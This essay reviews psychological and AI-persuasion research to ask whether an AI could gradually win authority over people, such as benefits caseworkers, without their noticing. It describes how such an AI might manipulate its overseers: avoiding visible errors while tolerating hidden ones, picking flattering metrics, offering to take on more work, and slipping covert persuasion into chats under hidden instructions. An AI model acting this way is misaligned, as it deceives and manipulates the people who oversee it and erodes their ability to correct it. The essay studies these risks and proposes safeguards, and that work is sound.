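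The second experiment asked householders to put a big, ugly sign in their front gardens telling people to drive carefully. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Among people who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, even though a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

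Later research found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the studies in 1983 and found that the effect was real but weak, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite effect. Meta-analyses have generally found an average correlation between 0.1 and 0.2. When about half of people comply, a correlation of that size means a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 59 points for the garden signs.

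The history of the benefits office resembles a foot-in-the-door sequence, since each new role for the assistant was a slightly larger request. But Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* says the technique fails when the same person makes both requests or when people have an incentive to comply. An AI assistant in an office would usually make all the requests itself. Staff would also be paid to use it, so they would have little reason to conclude that they were the kind of people who trust AI.

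Starting with a large request can also work. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a request that almost everyone refuses, then makes the smaller one they wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated it in 1975. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat in 2021 with similar rates of compliance. An AI that wanted to make recommendations could therefore ask to decide every claim, then settle for recommending. Research on requests gives it no general reason to prefer small steps, although a refused demand for full control would leave a record that a small step would not.

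### Approving a little more each time

In the best-known experiment on creeping misconduct, reported in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve somebody else's estimate of the amount inside. To approve, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the others saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14.

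From that point on, both groups saw identical estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of these estimates, and the group that had seen the jump approved 24%. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents, and the one-in-ten chance of a $5 fine cost 50 cents on average, so participants had almost no financial reason to approve it. In a second experiment, participants who had seen the gradual rise partly came to believe the inflated figures. When they then estimated the contents themselves, they guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others.

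These results are now too doubtful to rely on. Max Bazerman took part in a failed attempt to repeat a representative study from the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about where the data in joint papers came from, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He also said he had never had the raw data for any of the four studies. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* listing shows one failed replication of the paper and no successful one.

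Other research on gradual wrongdoing concerns people's own behaviour, and its findings conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at double the rate of people in the other conditions. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in four experiments on bribery. Participants were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first committed minor ones. One possible reason is that a single bad act is easier to excuse than a series. The evidence that people will accept almost anything in small enough steps is much weaker than the popularity of that belief suggests.

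### What counts as a problem

People's standards can also shift toward more vigilance. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to say whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. The effect persisted when people were warned about it or paid to resist it.

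If obvious abuses disappear, people may start to object to milder ones, so an AI may not avoid alarm by making its steps smaller. The reverse can also happen. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. Similarly, people in an office where AI makes more and more decisions might gradually come to object only to the most extreme cases.

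When researchers tell people after each answer whether they were right, people become less likely to label an ambiguous item as the thing they are looking for if that thing is rare. Airport baggage screeners have this problem with weapons. Caseworkers seldom learn which summaries were faulty, so the results without feedback probably describe them better. If an office started telling them, they could miss more of the rare errors.

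### Change that gives no signal

People can miss a slow change even while looking straight at it. Around 2000, the psychologist Daniel Simons and colleagues showed people photographs in which an object gradually changed colour or faded away over 12 seconds, and many didn't notice. In a 2006 experiment by David, Laloyaux and colleagues, a face in a scene gradually changed its expression, and 15% of observers noticed in a single viewing. The rate was about three times as high when a brief interruption hid the moment of change.

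A sudden change in a picture attracts attention because something visibly moves or flickers. A gradual change doesn't, so viewers have to compare the picture with their memory of how it looked earlier, and few people do that without a reason. The difference is usually obvious when the first and last pictures are side by side. The experiments behind these findings used photographs and lasted seconds, so they can't show that an official would miss a change in her department over four years. They do suggest that she would need an old record to compare the department with.

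Memory gives people a poor baseline for noticing slow change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted tweets about the weather in each county and week, and compared them with local temperatures over the previous 15 years. People tweeted more about unusual cold, but they no longer remarked on it in places where it had returned for more than five years in a row. They judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, and gave the most weight to the weather of two to four years earlier.

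Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made people gloomier after five to ten years. People had stopped talking about the temperatures without becoming comfortable with them. Silence about AI may not mean contentment either, since caseworkers could stop mentioning an assistant at meetings and dislike it as much as ever.

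A baseline that lags behind a steady trend also hides how far the trend has gone. Suppose the share of benefit claims that AI decides rises by 4 percentage points a year, or 80 points over 20 years. At the end of that period, someone who compares the present with five years earlier sees a rise of 20 points. They saw the same rise when they made that comparison 10 years ago, so the change looks no more alarming now than it did then.

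Nobody has measured how quickly this happens with AI. If people judged AI as they judge cold weather, their baseline in late 2026 would cover 2018 to 2024, with most weight on the last two years. Chatbots would already seem normal, but AI agents that run government services would not. Tweets are also an imperfect measure of what people notice, because people may still find something remarkable after they tire of saying so. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show whether people's beliefs about climate change shifted along with their tweets. Those beliefs depend on politics and on what people think scientists agree about, as well as on the weather.

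### Making slow change visible

People can see slow change if someone presents it well. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The two trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures, a difference of 0.4 SD. With records from real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the lake graph and 6.7 for the temperature graph.

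The lake graph works partly by making steady change look sudden. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of those who saw it reported a sudden shift in the data, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph, although the change was steady in both. A computer model that applied Bayes' rule was prone to the same mistake. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so in the model ordinary variation could account for a gradual rise. It less easily accounts for a lake that used to freeze and now doesn't.

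In another of the experiments, people who saw either the temperature graph or the lake graph rated the impact higher than people who saw no data, so even a plain historical record helps. But the participants saw 80 years at once, while people living through a change see one year at a time. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last, or whether people would get used to the lake graph as well.

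A benefits office could record how long caseworkers spend on each file and whether anyone opened the original documents. The average time might fall from 40 minutes to 35 and then to 31 without anyone commenting on it. The yes-or-no record would make it easier to see when people stopped opening the documents. The office would have to collect these figures itself, because an AI assistant seeking a larger role would have a reason to choose figures that made it look good.

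### From noticing to handing over authority

Mere exposure and illusory truth concern information. They could lead an official to like an AI assistant and believe what it often repeats, but she could do both for years and still refuse to let it decide anything. The foot-in-the-door technique concerns requests, which is closer to a transfer of authority. But it is less suited to an AI trying to avoid attention, because each request gives someone a chance to ask where the requests are leading and refuse.

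Habituation and shifting baselines could matter more for authority because neither requires anyone to agree to anything. If caseworkers stop noticing the reminder to check, and new staff assume that nobody ever read the whole file, the assistant's recommendations become decisions in practice. Gradual ethical erosion would be the closest match, since people in that experiment approved something they should have questioned, but the evidence for it no longer holds up.

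How control passes to AI therefore affects how likely people are to notice. A law that lets AI decide benefit claims is like a lake that stops freezing, because there is a clear date after which no person has to decide. Control that passes through habit has no such date unless someone sets a threshold in advance. For example, an office could decide in its first year with an AI assistant to suspend it if caseworkers open the original documents for fewer than half of all claims. By the fourth year, staff who had never worked any other way might see no reason to set the limit that high.

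## Whether AI influence on opinions lasts and adds up

An AI that influences people in steps too small to alarm them will change their opinions little unless the effect of each step lasts until the next. Researchers have often measured how much a single conversation with an AI changes people's opinions. They have less evidence on how much of that change lasts for weeks or months, and very little on what happens when an AI repeatedly tries to persuade the same people.

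### How far one conversation moves people

The most thorough experiments on single conversations compare AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a revised version of their paper that adds a survey of the same people months later. In three of the four experiments, people rated a statement about UK policy before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

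| Persuader | Preparation | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
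| AI systems | An instruction to rely on information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards but did not become measurably more persuasive. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

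The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made only about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

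An AI that slips a sentence or two into a conversation about something else would have to give up most of this advantage.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, 2,782 people from these three experiments rated the same statements again, five to ten months (median ten) after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers had not originally planned the follow-up.

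The effect took ten months to fade by 86%. If it faded by the same proportion every week, about 95.6% of it would remain from one week to the next. In the earlier example of a caseworker whose assistant shifts her view by 1 point a week, the total shift would then climb towards 23 points.

That calculation assumes a steady rate of fading, which two measurements can't confirm. Each conversation might instead lose most of its effect within days but leave a permanent effect of 1.9 points. Ten conversations would then leave 19 points, and the total would keep growing as long as new conversations worked as well as the first.

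Later conversations would probably persuade less than the first, because someone who has heard an AI's best arguments has less to learn from hearing them again. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions through long discussions with a language model and found that changes of stance dwindled towards zero, with people mostly keeping their positions from the 21st turn on. That was within a single conversation, and an AI that came back a month later with new evidence might be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

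### Persuading people to act

An opinion that fades in a few months can still do lasting damage if the person acts on it first. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI systems tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

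The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Leading them through growing verbal commitments, much like a foot-in-the-door sequence within one conversation, raised signing by 20.6 points. Letting the AI choose freely among all the methods raised it most, by 23.7 points.

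The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In a benefits office, getting supporters to act might matter more than changing minds. A manager who already likes the assistant but hasn't got round to changing the procedure needs only a push. Once she signs the new procedure, it stays in force even if her enthusiasm fades.

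Signing a petition takes a minute and almost no effort, whereas a new procedure needs the agreement of other people who haven't had the conversation. There is also no sign that persuading someone to act once makes them more likely to act again. When AI was tested against canvassers, AI conversations raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. As with the signatures, nobody asked for the donations back. But when participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

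### Moral judgements after two weeks

One small experiment appears to show an effect that grew with time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot, for five minutes each. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four acts, they talked with another chatbot about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

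Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's effect on people's ratings strengthened over two weeks. Among the 47 people who answered again, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Where the chatbot urged strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Only 26 of the 47 had both kinds of conversation.

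The further change after the conversation was small enough to be chance, and regression to the mean could also explain it. People who give an unusually high rating on one day tend to give a more average one later, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so regression would look like delayed persuasion. In the supplement, Teng and colleagues compare the ratings that the chatbot had lowered with control ratings that also began above 5. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change measurably. The gap between them therefore narrowed, as it would if the chatbot's effect were fading.

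The immediate effect held up in the same comparison, so the experiment is decent evidence that five minutes with a chatbot can shift a moral judgement. It is weaker evidence that people didn't notice the influence. Teng and colleagues infer this from participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can like a chatbot, find it convincing and still know that it is meant to change their mind.

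### Whether people argue back

People may defend their opinions less vigorously against an AI than against a person. *From People to Prompts* (2026), by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

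Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, or doubted that it could hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. This didn't require them to trust or admire the AI.

Other evidence is mixed on whether people are persuaded more when they think they are talking to an AI. Reason reported on an earlier debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But participants formed that belief themselves, so those who guessed "AI" may have differed in other ways. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which talking to an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. Perhaps the reluctance to argue matters most on subjects where facts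 are scarce, like the best time to exercise.

If people argue back less, their new opinions might not last as long, because psychologists have found that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. But in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had expected the AI's effect to fade faster, since its long, fast messages left people little time to think of objections.

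A caseworker who disagrees with a colleague's recommendation might argue with him. If the recommendation came from software, she would probably override it or let it stand, and she would never have to state her objection.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, the AI had a set subject and a few minutes with a person who had no other task. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, published in November 2026) is the closest test so far of the gradual manipulation hypothesis, because it put the persuasion inside an assistant that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had an AI assistant could bring a file of their preferences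 from it.

For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instruction about the policy that the experiment would test. Participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
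- For 1,106 people, the chatbot stayed as it was.
- Another 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot inside a survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait for such a moment and then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation, or to add nothing if no such moment came. A second AI model checked whether each addition seemed natural, and if one in a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

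After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued for, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, roughly ten times as far. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that stealth would shift support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

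The small effect on the main scale is only just distinguishable from zero, in a test that looked for movement in one direction only. Participants also answered a single question about basic income in seven surveys during the eight weeks. None of those surveys showed a detectable effect, and the estimates, which ranged from –0.020 to 0.023 SD, did not clearly build up over time.

### Scarce openings and weak arguments

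A badly chosen AI model or a badly written instruction could have produced the same result, so the researchers checked both and found that the models could persuade people who discussed the subject with them. In a separate experiment, single conversations about basic income with the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted people's opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD respectively. The researchers had also tried a similar hidden instruction during the first four weeks, when they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A chatbot that argued for the benefits of social media shifted opinions by 0.17 SD compared with one that gave both sides.

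Velez and colleagues partly attribute the small effect to how rarely such conversations occurred. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. This nearly doubled that share in three weeks, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Unlike a campaign that texts voters, the chatbot already had people's attention, but it could raise basic income only when a relevant subject came up.

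Most political subjects would have offered even fewer chances. Questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Starting a political discussion seems harder than keeping it going. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), paid participants could stop after two turns of a political conversation with an AI, but stayed for seven on average.

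The second explanation is that the mentions were weak. Hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side shifted people's opinions by an estimated 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, which suggests that rarity was not the whole problem. The researchers calculated this by dividing the average effect, 0.034 SD, by the extra share of people who heard such an argument because of the hidden instruction, 51%. The method assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable here.

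Sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. This fits the finding from the debating experiments that an AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information. Someone who asks how to budget for a new baby and gets two sentences about a national income policy at the end has little information to consider.

More mentions didn't shift opinions further either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of the group with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further than those of the lowest third.

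These figures also limit what the experiment can show about whether persuasion adds up. People in the stealth group heard the chatbot argue its side in only 1.2 conversations on average, and more than half never did. So although the assistant was allowed to persuade people over a long period, most of them did not experience repeated persuasion. The weekly surveys had little chance to detect a build-up, since most of the group had heard no such arguments before the final weeks. The experiment is good evidence that it is hard for a discreet AI to argue its side repeatedly, but much weaker evidence about the effects of doing so.

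### Whether a longer campaign would have worked

If the effect of stealth persuasion kept growing at the rate of the first eight weeks and none of it faded, it would take about 19 months to match the effect of the one open conversation. How much would fade is uncertain. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again four weeks after the end, but dropped the survey because the first effect was so small.

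The social media trial gives some evidence of how long the influence lasts, because its participants kept answering the same questions after the hidden instruction was removed. The effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and was 0.03 after nine weeks, when the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The effect on one belief was more persistent, and for at least eight weeks participants who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

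Keeping about 16% of the effect after nine weeks means keeping roughly 81% from one week to the next, so it faded much faster than in the debating experiments. At that rate, if the stealth chatbot had kept pushing equally hard every week, its effect would have levelled off at about 0.04 SD, barely above its level after eight weeks. With 95.6% lasting from week to week, it would have reached about 0.11 SD. Both are far below the 0.36 SD of a single open conversation. The calculation is rough because the chatbot reached more people in the later weeks than in the earlier ones, but it suggests that running the campaign for longer would not have been enough to make it effective.

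Another hint that the effect fades quickly is that it was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 SD among those who had given it one in the previous week. But people who talk about money the day before a survey may be unusual, and the researchers warn against reading these figures as cause and effect.

### What the users noticed

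The stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, so few individuals could have been sure that something was wrong, but a company or researcher comparing a thousand users with a thousand others would detect them.

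Suspicion therefore rose more than three times as much as opinions moved. The ratio was similar in the open conversation, which raised the sense of bias by 1.28 SD and moved opinions by 0.36 SD. On these rather imprecise figures, going slowly and quietly produced less suspicion and less opinion change, but did not let the AI change opinions more for each unit of suspicion. Small amounts of suspicion may still be safer for a manipulator if people act only when their suspicion passes some threshold.

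In this experiment, the stealth group trusted the platform about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. They said they would be less inclined to use it in future, but they were paid for each week they were active, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have left without the payments.

### What a more determined persuader could do

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers picked a subject on which opinions are weakly held and politicians in both parties have favoured similar ideas. They paid people to talk to the chatbot and steered them towards economics when openings ran short. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

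Other features of the study limited the chatbot's influence. The researchers kept the instruction restrained because a covert campaign has to avoid suspicion. They changed only the instruction, and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a company with its own model could, or give the chatbot slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for four weeks, whereas many people have used theirs for years. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

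The chatbot was also arguing for one policy, basic income, and had few opportunities to bring it up, which explains much of the weak result. An AI that tried to make people depend on it more would have more opportunities, because it could offer to do more in almost any task. "I can handle these for you next time" is a natural end to a conversation about a spreadsheet, a holiday or a tenancy agreement, and it needs no argument. The assistant in the benefits office has an opportunity to make such an offer in every file it handles.

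Brief mentions might still have little effect in the office, just as two sentences about a national policy had little effect on people who had other things on their minds. But a benefits summary is all the caseworker reads about a claim, and the experiment tested nothing like it. The AI would be choosing the facts for a decision she has to make that morning, so the effect would only need to last until she decided.

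### Four conversations in four weeks

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports data on repeated whole conversations instead of brief mentions. Each of 770 Italian adults had four conversations, a week apart, with the same AI model about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Every conversation lasted ten turns, and a hidden instruction told the model never to let the user change the subject. After each conversation, people reported how much it had changed their opinion, how convinced they still were by their original arguments, and how much of an imaginary €100 they would give to a relevant charity rather than keep.

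Nobody could avoid the topic, so the data solve the problem of scarce openings, but they can't yet show whether influence adds up. The paper describes how Carrillo and colleagues collected and checked the data, and reports no trend in opinions over the four weeks. It describes no control group that skipped the conversations, so even a clear trend might have come from the news or from answering the same questions four times. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to win them over to a particular view. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and those who found the AI tiresome or pushy may well have been among the first to leave.

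A better test would randomly assign people to one, four or twelve persuasive conversations on the same subject and go on surveying them for a year. Nobody has published such an experiment, which would show whether the fourth conversation adds as much as the first and whether opinions fade more slowly when people have heard them defended many times.

### Opinions about AI control

None of these studies measured whether people became more willing to accept control by AI. They measured opinions on public policy, basic income, social media and the morality of various acts, along with signatures and small donations. Velez and colleagues came closest, measuring attitudes towards AI with a seven-item index at the end of the eight weeks. The stealth group scored 0.05 SD higher than the others, which could easily be chance. Their chatbot argued about income, so there was little reason to expect attitudes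 towards AI to change.

Opinions on AI control might be easier or harder to change than opinions on issues such as climate change. Most people have thought less about whether an AI should decide benefit claims, and unsettled opinions change more easily. But an AI that argues for being given more control has an obvious conflict of interest, which should make people warier.

The petition experiments suggest that a shift in opinion is a poor predictor of behaviour. An experiment on gradual manipulation would therefore have to count the decisions a caseworker hands over to the AI as well as ask for her opinion.

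## How reliance on automated systems grows

People hand decisions to machines even when the machines do nothing to persuade them. Pilots who supervise an autopilot, for example, may come to check it less and lose some of the skill they would need to fly without it. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots existed, so there is more evidence on how people's habits change around machines than on how their opinions do.

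Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers who consider people unreliable automate most of a job in a factory, power plant or aircraft, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gradually becomes worse at taking over because manual skill and rarely used knowledge both fade, yet emergencies demand more skill than normal operation. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator taking over in an emergency has no time for that.

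People also find it hard to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a caseworker can sign a recommendation without taking in what it says.

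Bainbridge worried that later operators of automated plants would never acquire the skills the first ones relied on, which came from years of manual work. A benefits office would lose such skills when the last caseworker who had assessed claims unaided retired. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice.

### Watching, following and taking over

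Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence of automation complacency in 1993. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others the system alternated every ten minutes between handling 14 of 16 malfunctions and handling only 9. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the changing one.

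When volunteers had only the engine to watch, they caught failures well with either system. Complacency therefore depends on what else people have to do, and a caseworker with forty files has many other demands on their attention. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

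Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

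That gap overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the help that people got from correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a cleaner measure, which counts only cases where a person first reaches the right answer alone and then switches to the machine's wrong one. People also defer to wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

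People who hand a task to a machine can have trouble taking it back, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, people who had left the decisions entirely to the system took longer to decide than those who had worked without it, and understood the situation less well. In a driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to in situations that weren't urgent. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A benefits office that had to hire and train new assessors could take months to resume making its own decisions.

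### Trust and visible errors

Relying on a machine is often sensible. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to use a system where they shouldn't, and too little leads them to neglect a useful tool. A person's average trust can seem right even when they make both mistakes. For example, a caseworker might trust an assistant too much on disability claims and too little on rent.

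Lee and See distinguished trust based on a system's performance from trust based on how it works or what its designers built it to do. A caseworker who has seen an AI assistant produce a thousand good summaries knows a lot about its performance but may know nothing about what its training rewarded.

Experiments on forecasting seem to contradict the research on complacency. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let people choose whether their pay would depend on human forecasts or on those of a statistical model. One experiment used forecasts of how well business-school applicants would do as students. About two-thirds of people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and their errors. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, so many of those who rejected it gave up money. Dietvorst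 and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

The findings are compatible because people can react only to errors they know about. Participants in the forecasting experiments learned the right answer after each forecast, so they could see every error. In the flight simulator, people had to find the failures themselves, and a failure they missed gave them no reason to trust the system less. Reliance should therefore grow most easily where errors are rare or hard to see, and fall sharply after an obvious one. An AI seeking a larger role would have good reason to avoid obvious errors, but much less reason to avoid those people are unlikely to notice, such as leaving a letter out of a summary.

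In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting caseworkers overrule an assistant might therefore lead them to rely on it more, even if they seldom did so.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

A simple model shows when it makes sense to stop checking. Suppose a caseworker knows nothing about a new assistant and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it then works n times without a failure, Bayes' rule gives this estimate of the risk that it will fail next time:

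estimated risk = 1 / (n + 2)

Her estimate of the risk of failure starts at 1/2, falls to 1/12 after ten good results and reaches 1/100 after 98. She should check a result only while the expected loss, which is the risk multiplied by the loss from an undetected failure, is greater than the cost of checking. Suppose a failure would cost the office £500 and a check costs £5. After 98 good results, the expected loss has fallen to £5, the same as the cost of a check, so she stops checking.

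If a failure would cost £5,000, she continues until she has seen 998 good results. If a failure would cost £500 but each check costs £25, she stops after 18. The model therefore predicts less checking where checks are laborious, as they especially are for long, fluent summaries of thick files. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people do defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

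The same formula allows for a milder version of algorithm aversion. With one failure in n uses, the estimated risk is 2/(n + 2), so she needs a record of 198 results, instead of 98, before she stops checking. She becomes more careful but keeps using the assistant, whereas many of Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model that was better than people.

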